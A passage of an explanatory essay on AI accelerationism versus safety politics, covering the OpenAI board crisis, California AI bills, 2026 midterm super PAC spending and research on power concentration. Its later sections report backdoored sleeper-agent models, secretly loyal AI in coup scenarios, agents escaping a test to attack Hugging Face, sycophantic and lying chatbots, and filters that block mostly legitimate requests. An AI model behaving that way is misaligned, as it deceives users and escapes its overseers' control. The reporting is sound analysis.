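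In 2024, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had tried to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for OpenAI. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down. It did not find that the directors had acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that they had been within their rights but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI chose the reviewers and published only a summary, so the findings are not conclusive.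 But Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, also said the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety.

| Evidence for an ideological fight | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Toner and McCauley had links to effective altruism | They could not remove Altman without Sutskever and D'Angelo |
| Toner's paper praised Anthropic's caution | Altman's alleged response to the paper was itself a reason for distrust |
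| Toner said Altman misinformed the board about safety processes | She also cited the startup fund and the launch of ChatGPT |
| Sutskever testified that the board discussed a merger with Anthropic | The discussion took place after the firing |

Safety did matter in the firing, because directors cannot supervise a dangerous technology if they cannot trust what the chief executive tells them, but that is different from firing him for going too fast. There is even less evidence that Altman's supporters were accelerationists. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and Sutskever himself signed their letter. Many were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk.

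The crisis still changed how the two sides saw each other. Supporters of e/acc treated Altman's return as a victory over effective altruism, while some people who were worried about AI lost faith in company boards and turned to legislation.

### California's SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care if its model then caused a critical harm, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

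Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would hurt startups and open-source developers. Most startups would have had no duties under the bill because they could not afford to train a model above its $100 million threshold. The stronger argument concerned the open models that startups build on. Under the final text, a company that published a model's weights could remain responsible for a version that somebody else had modified for less than $10 million. Meta said developers would be reluctant to publish their models if they were liable for what other people did with them.

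Supporters could answer that a model's developer decides whether to publish it and can test how easily people remove its safeguards. But a developer afraid of being sued might keep even a harmless model closed.

OpenAI objected to the bill mainly because it came from a state. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote in August that Congress should regulate frontier AI, and that a California law might slow innovation and drive engineers elsewhere. Anthropic took a middle position. In July it asked Wiener to drop penalties for companies whose models had not yet done harm and to concentrate on deterring disasters. After he accepted many of its changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain.

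In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. Some were contradicting their employers. Musk also supported the bill, while LeCun and Ng opposed it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He said that a law based on the size and cost of models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

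### Who should make the rules?

Opponents of state AI laws then tried to block them through Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei publicly opposed this moratorium because Congress had no national standard to replace the state laws. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

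Republican governors and attorneys general had objected to losing their powers, and some senators wanted to protect state laws on children's safety or on the use of musicians' voices, so the vote did not show that all 99 senators wanted strict AI rules. Shortly before the vote, Marsha Blackburn had also withdrawn her support for a shorter moratorium that she had co-written. Congress declined to revive the idea in its annual defence bill that December. Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.

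Meanwhile, states continued to pass AI laws. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who reveal dangers. Anthropic endorsed it. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, whose sponsors included Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator running for Congress.

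The case for a single national rule is reasonable in principle, because if 20 states each required a different test for the same danger, developers would spend money on paperwork that made nobody safer. But a company can often satisfy every state by meeting the strictest state's rule. Overriding state laws without passing a national one would leave no rule, so the case for overriding them depends largely on whether Congress passes a national law first.

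### The battle for Congress

This disagreement dominated the AI industry's spending on the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC founded in August 2025, backs candidates who want light regulation and a single set of national rules. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Nearly all of Leading the Future's money came from four people. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker that uses federal election filings.

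The rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's parent organisation, the non-profit Public First Action. Many journalists assumed that the first $20 million would pay for election campaigns, but Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* corrected this, and Anthropic (2026) confirms that neither gift can be used to influence elections. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for the group's educational work, other donors' money can go to elections. The public cannot check who most of those donors are, because the law does not require the non-profit to name them.

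Money also moves between committees. Leading the Future had received about $76 million by 14 October and had passed $47 million to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Adding those transfers to what the other committees then spent counts the same dollars twice.

| Spending | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | $37.3 million | Independent spending in 50 federal races |
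| Leading the Future network, wider count | At least $54 million | All midterm spending reported by a news agency |
| Public First network | $23.3 million | Independent spending in 14 federal races by 22 October |
| Public First network, its own figure | More than $63 million | All midterm spending |
| All AI super PACs | $79 million | 68 House and Senate seats |

The narrower figures for the two networks come from Citation Needed and its companion page, *Public First*. The wider ones come from NDTV Profit's wire report *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives the total for all AI super PACs. The wider counts may include state races and issue advertising, so they do not necessarily contradict the filings.

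The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Bores came second to Micah Lasher. One advertisement against Bores claimed that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" and crush innovation, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.2 million opposing him. Public First's Democratic arm spent $15.03 million supporting him, or 81% of its spending on candidates, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

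Leading the Future could claim to have punished the sponsor of a law it disliked. But Bores's supporters spent nearly twice as much and lost, so money alone did not decide the race. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan notes, so voters could reject Bores without rejecting regulation.

The result probably made politicians warier of the industry's money, but it hurt the fund. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, according to NDTV Profit. In October the investor Ron Conway, who had given $500,000, said he would not donate again, and Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

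### The midterm results

By the general election, both networks had largely stopped paying for close races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from election filings that just 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He attributes the retreat to public anger about data centres and jobs. Leading the Future's largest exception was in South Carolina, where its network spent $5.2 million, by Citation Needed's count, on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

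| Candidate | Main AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (Democrat, New York) | $15.0 million for, $8.2 million against | Lost the primary |
| Darline Graham (Republican, South Carolina) | $5.2 million for, from Leading the Future's network | Lost the general election |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (Democrat, Illinois) | $1.4 million for, from Leading the Future's network | Lost the primary |
| Valerie Foushee (Democrat, North Carolina) | $1.6 million for, from Public First's network | Won the primary |
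| Scott Singer (Republican, Florida) | $0.9 million for, from Public First's network | Lost the general election |

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 had won when NDTV Profit published the results, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17, of whom ten had won. These figures are weak evidence of which network was more effective, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. If a fund backed 40 candidates who each had a 97% chance of winning and eight who each had a 40% chance, an average of 42 would win even if its money changed no votes.

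Public First helped Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had championed an AI law in Colorado, win seats in the House. Leading the Future had more trouble turning victories into support for its agenda. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat whom it supported with $1.1 million, called for federal guardrails.

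Still, the fund doesn't need to persuade most of Congress. Its spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents can therefore stop a bill with 41 senators, or trade their votes for weaker terms. A national law overriding state laws would also need 60 votes, which is one reason neither network's win rate is much of a guide to what Congress will do.

NDTV Profit describes both networks as promoters of AI that get most of their money from the technology industry, so this was not a contest between supporters and opponents of AI. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, campaigned more directly against the industry's allies. It spent more than $1 million on campaigns against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and the Montana Republican Aaron Flint, both of whom lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

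### Employees, executives and investors

Many employees in the industry have made different political donations from its richest people, though the sums are hardly comparable. Anthropic's employees other than Amodei gave about $2.2 million to Public First's super PACs, by Citation Needed's count in October, and Amodei gave $1 million. The employees included Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 complaining that it had put products before safety. A researcher at Meta gave $50,000, according to Transformer, even though Zuckerberg sees little need for a general slowdown.

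Employees who donate are not typical of their colleagues, and those at Anthropic share their company's commercial interests. Signing an open letter is easier than donating, and open letters reach more people. According to Bloomberg, more than 1,100 employees of AI firms had signed *Pacing the Frontier* when it appeared in July 2026, two months before Amodei published his essay with nearly the same title. About a tenth as many had signed the letter for SB 1047, although the companies were smaller then. The leading developers employ many thousands of people, so the concern was widespread, but most employees may not have shared it.

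Executives disagree with each other at least as much as with their staff. Amodei supported SB 53 and wants limits on the pace of development, while Brockman paid for a campaign against the kind of state law that Amodei had defended. Altman agreed with Amodei in September 2026 that the industry should control the pace of frontier development, but OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. In both cases, the leaders' positions depended partly on who would write the rule and whether it would also bind their competitors.

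Investors are divided as well, but the biggest political donors among them mostly favour speed. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million during the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. Only $50 million of it went to Leading the Future. Investors in Anthropic also profit from rapid AI development, even if they like the company's caution. Conway's change of mind shows that investors also worry about their reputations.

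### How many people want faster AI?

The best evidence on researchers comes from a survey by AI Impacts in autumn 2023. Katja Grace and her colleagues received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15% of those they contacted. Not every respondent got every question. Grace and her colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally.

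| Preferred rate | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Researchers were almost evenly split, with slightly more wanting faster progress than slower. The question's assumption matters because someone could answer "somewhat slower" and still oppose a pause by American companies alone. The question also refers to the speed of progress in 2023. Progress has since accelerated, so a researcher content with the speed then might consider today's too fast.

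The respondents had published research papers, and many worked at universities, so they do not represent the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic. They also answered before the incidents of 2026. Still, their answers make it hard to argue that experts as a group want either a slowdown or acceleration. About 70% did think society should give AI safety research a higher priority, but people can hold that view whatever speed of development they prefer.

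The American public is much more cautious. In July 2023, YouGov polled about 1,000 voters for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, and found that 72% wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In spring 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Gallup's question paired slower development with rules that most people want, so it measures support for those rules better than it measures a desire for slower AI.

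Public opinion may have hardened since then. In the NBC exit poll on 3 November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reports. In exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decisions. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that night, according to Stan. People who vote against a data centre may be worried about electricity bills, water or noise and have no view on how fast models should improve.

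AI researchers are probably more enthusiastic about speed than the public because they are more optimistic about AI. In 2024 surveys by the Pew Research Center, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Experts know more about the technology, but they are also more likely to earn a living from it, while the public includes people whose jobs it might replace.

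## How have safety researchers responded?

In December 2023, days after Forbes revealed that Guillaume Verdon was Beff Jezos, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote a long reply to e/acc. He condemned Forbes for exposing Verdon but accused Verdon of welcoming a future in which AI probably replaces everyone. He estimated that only about 15% of people who used the e/acc label shared that view. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that he and Verdon had much to debate, since they seemed to predict the same results and disagree only about whether those results were good.

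Some of Mowshowitz's readers thought he had misjudged Verdon, who expects AI successors to be conscious and trusts markets to make AI behave well. If they were right, the two sides also disagree about the factual question of whether competition would keep AI aligned with human interests.

### Leahy's debate with Verdon

Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, debated Verdon in ML Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024). He began by asking whether societies should ban any technology at all. Verdon eventually agreed that they might have to ban some, according to *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a viewer's critical notes on LessWrong. Leahy also asked whether people should publish blueprints for the F-16 fighter jet, and then whether they should publish an AI that could design one.

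Leahy's main argument compared technological progress to rolling dice. Someone who keeps rolling without removing the bad faces will eventually roll a catastrophe. If each new technology has a 1% chance of ending civilisation, the chance that one of the first 100 does so is 63%. But if people learn enough each time to cut the next technology's risk by a tenth, the total risk stays below 10% however long they continue. The argument therefore depends on how quickly safety improves.

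The viewer objected that Leahy was wrong to assume his opponents would never stop, because they could keep reassessing the danger. Verdon said much the same. He agreed that institutions should improve, but thought it was far too early for AI policy. When Leahy asked how anyone would know the right time, Verdon said only that it wasn't now.

The viewer did suggest that people would probably need to slow down if an AI that was supposed to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft hacked its own computer instead. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did something similar when they escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, although, unlike the Minecraft AI, they were being tested on their hacking skills. Companies and politicians still disagreed about slowing down after that warning, so anyone who plans to stop later needs to decide in advance what would justify stopping and who would act on it.

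In *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, Mowshowitz concluded that he, Leahy and Verdon had remarkably similar ideas of how the world works. He said he could happily work with the more reasonable version of Verdon that sometimes appeared in the debate, but complained that Verdon kept switching between modest claims and much bolder ones.

### Would competition keep AI on our side?

Verdon expects customers to reward AI that serves them. Leahy answered that competition needs limits, and Mowshowitz agrees. Companies compete on price and quality partly because the state stops them from burning down each other's factories. AI systems that competed for money and influence would need similar limits, and someone strong enough to enforce them. AI systems more capable than the police and the courts could gain more by breaking the rules than by pleasing customers.

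In an August 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Pick Your Poison*, Mowshowitz gave two examples of markets failing to punish misaligned AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered people so much that some still demand its return. OpenAI's o3 often lied, but people used it because it was the best reasoning model available. He accepts that customers want reliability, and thinks this has helped Anthropic, but says they want capability more.

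These are fairly mild faults, and customers would probably react more strongly to an AI that stole from them. In April 2025, OpenAI also withdrew an especially flattering version of GPT-4o within days, after users complained. But markets are bad at correcting flattery, because many customers enjoy it.

Some safety researchers have become more hopeful about markets. David Dalrymple, known for his work on the British research programme Safeguarded AI, used to put the chance of catastrophe at about 70% and now puts it below 5%, according to the podcast host Nathan Labenz. Dalrymple thinks training models on written principles makes them good, and that customers will push developers towards this method.

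Mowshowitz doubts that every developer would adopt it. He also argues that alignment wouldn't be enough, because AI systems that obeyed their owners could still compete with each other until people had no influence left. For example, if there were a 5% chance that alignment fails and a 20% chance that people lose out even if it succeeds, the total risk would be 5% plus a fifth of the remaining 95%, or 24%.

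There may also be fewer competitors than it seems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that one to five companies might each run a million copies of one to three leading models. About ten models would then make almost every decision. Copies of one model are likely to have the same faults, so a million of them would check each other much less well than a million people would.

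### Do safety rules concentrate power?

Accelerationists say that safety rules would leave too few people in control of AI. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) describes Verdon as wanting AGI to arrive quickly and stay beyond the control of any single company or government. Safety rules could hinder that aim in several ways, and each needs a separate answer.

Under a licensing system, officials decide who may build frontier AI, and they could refuse a company because they dislike its politics. This is a realistic worry, since a judge found in August 2026 that the American government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Legislators can avoid the problem by imposing duties on developers without requiring them to get permission. Mowshowitz favours strict liability, which would hold even careful developers responsible if their AI did something a person could go to prison for. But large companies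 can afford damages and insurance more easily than small ones, so liability could favour them too.

Large companies might also use expensive rules to keep out rivals, as Andreessen warns. The All-In podcast's hosts argued in *The Fight Over Open Source AI, Anthropic's $1.5B Payout* (2026) that a ban on Chinese open models would amount to regulatory capture by Anthropic and OpenAI. Supporters of regulation usually respond by proposing size thresholds. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. An annual cost of $5 million, which would close a small startup, would be less than 1% of such a company's revenue.

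Thresholds protect newcomers but, as Buterin warned, they go out of date. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. A model that takes three times the threshold to train today would take a third of the threshold in two years, and would be just as dangerous. Lowering the threshold would cover such models, but it would also cover the smaller developers it was meant to protect.

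Audits are a lighter measure because an auditor can reveal a problem without deciding who may build AI. But auditors have told Labenz that their first priority is to get invited back. Mowshowitz is less worried because users may notice within a day or two if a company exaggerates its chatbot's honesty, but this reasoning applies only to faults that users can see.

Rules on compute would require someone to monitor it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and recommend exempting small-scale computing. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), suggesting that nobody should own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Verdon, who wants a right to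 own compute, has good reason to object to their plan but much less reason to object to inspections of the largest data centres.

A single state project would concentrate power most directly, and several safety researchers oppose one for that reason. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, tentatively concluded in 2024 that Western countries shouldn't merge their AGI projects. Mowshowitz also agrees with Zuckerberg that delaying public releases is a mistake, but his reason is that a delay would give developers sole access to their best models, which they could use to build better ones. He would instead limit both training and the compute available to unreleased models.

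Safety researchers also reply that an unrestrained race could concentrate power faster than any regulator could, because the leader could rapidly widen its lead once AI did most AI research. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch to investors predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Epoch AI had counted 17 changes of leader by June 2026, which is evidence against that prediction so far, but weaker evidence about what would happen if AI did nearly all the research.

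Mowshowitz thinks people on both sides avoid facing half of the problem. If one group controls advanced AI, it can keep some decisions for humans, but it has enormous power. If many groups compete, they have to hand more and more decisions to AI to keep up, and nobody controls the outcome. "None of these decisions are good," he says. He thinks people tend to choose the danger they understand less well and hope it isn't real. Buterin's d/acc is one attempt to avoid both dangers, as a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* explains.

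### How a few people could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and their colleague Lukas Finnveden examine how a small group could use AI to take over a country. One danger, which Buterin and Aschenbrenner also fear, is that obedient robot soldiers would never refuse an order. AI could also make a coup easier to keep secret by replacing most of the people involved. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.004%. With ten people, it is about 90%.

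Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this might happen. In the first, the head of a state or company replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader instead of the law. In the second, a few people at an AI company train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and the model passes this loyalty on to the successors it helps build. The army might then buy systems that would betray it. In the third, a few people have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

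Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the evidence is about individual parts of one. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Developers can therefore hide harmful behaviour in a model, though a trigger based on the year is much simpler than loyalty to a person across many situations.

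In another, more encouraging Anthropic experiment in 2025, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only use the model as a customer would, without seeing its weights or training data. Users are therefore likely to miss a secret loyalty, even though they notice when a chatbot lies. Auditors need much more access than most companies give them.

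Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI for secret loyalties, training it to refuse to help with coups, and buying military systems from several suppliers. They want governments to avoid concentrating AI development in a single project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, and they want companies to share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups. Verdon would probably go further and publish the weights, which would prevent exclusive access and let anyone look for hidden loyalties. But users could then remove the model's refusal to help with a coup.

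### Losing power without a coup

People could also lose power gradually, without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture spreads through human minds. If AI filled these roles better, institutions would have less reason to consider what people want.

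Each change could make the others harder to resist. A government that collected most of its taxes from AI companies would listen to them more than to voters. The companies could then pay for AI-made media that convinced voters this was normal. This could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner, so Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems is not enough. They say nobody has a plausible plan to stop the process.

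They support the argument by comparing such governments to oil states, which can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in a 2011 study and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state no longer needs much of its citizens' money, although oil states still need people to do most jobs.

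Kulveit and colleagues, like Buterin, think competition might make things worse by favouring organisations that let AI make decisions. Their account is close to Nick Land's, except that they regard the outcome as a disaster to prevent. They suggest measuring human influence over the economy and politics, so that people notice its decline while they can still act.

### A century of change in ten years

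MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that institutions may not have time to respond. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. For human decision-makers, it would be like living through a century of normal technological change while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

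They think AI will probably produce a century's progress in less than ten years. In early 2025, the computation used to train leading models was growing about 4.5-fold a year. Better training methods gave a further threefold improvement each year, as did better ways of using trained models, though Anthropic's estimate for the latter was informal. Together, these gains were equivalent to increasing computation more than 30-fold a year.

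A rapid rise in computation doesn't guarantee an equally rapid rise in discoveries. If experiments that AI cannot shorten take up a tenth of a project's time, even infinitely fast AI can make the project only ten times as fast. If they take up half, the limit is twice as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug development would speed up less than mathematics. This also weakens the case for haste, since cures are the main benefit of moving quickly.

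They do not claim that rapid progress would be worse than progress at the usual pace, and they hope it will bring longer lives and great wealth. But they list "human takeover" among the dangers, and want democratic countries to share the data centres and chip supply chains so that no single group controls them. They also want many people to have access to frontier AI, and argue that agreements to share power must be made before progress speeds up.

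### Did accelerationists prompt this research?

The research appeared after e/acc had made concentrated power a popular complaint, but the concern is older. In 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote about the risk of new technology making a totalitarian world government permanent. Bostrom discussed in 2014 how one AI project might gain control of the world. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In 2019, the safety researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual loss of human influence.

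The researchers' own explanations also suggest that the idea came from a debate among themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they are arguing against the view, common among people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on solving alignment. Kulveit and colleagues contrast their account with the sudden takeovers that safety researchers usually discuss. Accelerationists may still have made these subjects seem more urgent, or made readers more receptive to them, but that would be a much smaller influence than supplying the idea.

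Their influence is easier to see in how safety researchers talk about policy. In 2023, Mowshowitz praised Buterin's version of techno-optimism as a promising way forward. He also opposes laws that prescribe particular training methods, because governments are slow to remove bad requirements. Safety researchers' ideas have influenced the other side too. Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047 who now works at OpenAI, signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in 2026. The Cognitive Revolution quotes him as wanting a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's". He also wrote that with even moderate prudence, things will probably go extremely well, which Mowshowitz thinks is far too optimistic.

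### Resilience instead of restriction

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet. They reject both the hope that superintelligence will soon transform everything and the fear that it will soon kill everyone. Models may improve quickly, they argue, but companies, hospitals and courts will take decades to reorganise their work around them, which leaves time to find and correct problems.

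Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to limits on who may have advanced AI. A request for an email often doesn't show whether the user is a salesperson or a fraudster, so it is difficult to stop fraud at that point. Email filters, browsers and banks have more context and can stop it later. Narayanan and Kapoor also want incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, more technical experts in government, and competition that includes open models. They warn that if everyone relies on a few approved models, one flaw could affect thousands of products at once.

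Resilience works best when early failures are small enough to learn from. Mowshowitz points out that cyberattacks tend to give such warnings, because attackers reach the easy targets first. An engineered virus may give none, since it either spreads on its own or it doesn't. He therefore defends Anthropic's very broad filters on biology questions, even if more than 99% of the requests they block are legitimate. So Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is more convincing for fraud and hacking than for pandemics, although better vaccines and cleaner air would also help against pandemics.

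It also depends on slow adoption, which did not protect Hugging Face from the agents that attacked it during a test. Hugging Face recovered, as supporters of resilience can point out, but recovering from an attack on hospitals or power stations would be harder.

People who disagree about superintelligence can still agree on some policies. In 2024, Kokotajlo and Ball co-wrote an article asking frontier developers to reveal new capabilities, publish their safety arguments and protect whistleblowers. They later took part in an "anti-debate", which Boeree describes in *Anti-debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy*. They first argued normally about whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Each then had to make the best case for the other's view and look for weaknesses in his own.

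In a joint article in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also agreed with Kokotajlo and several of his colleagues that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. They still disagreed about how likely that was. Transparency appeals to both sides because it would help settle the question, whereas a licensing system or a pause requires governments to act before they know the answer.
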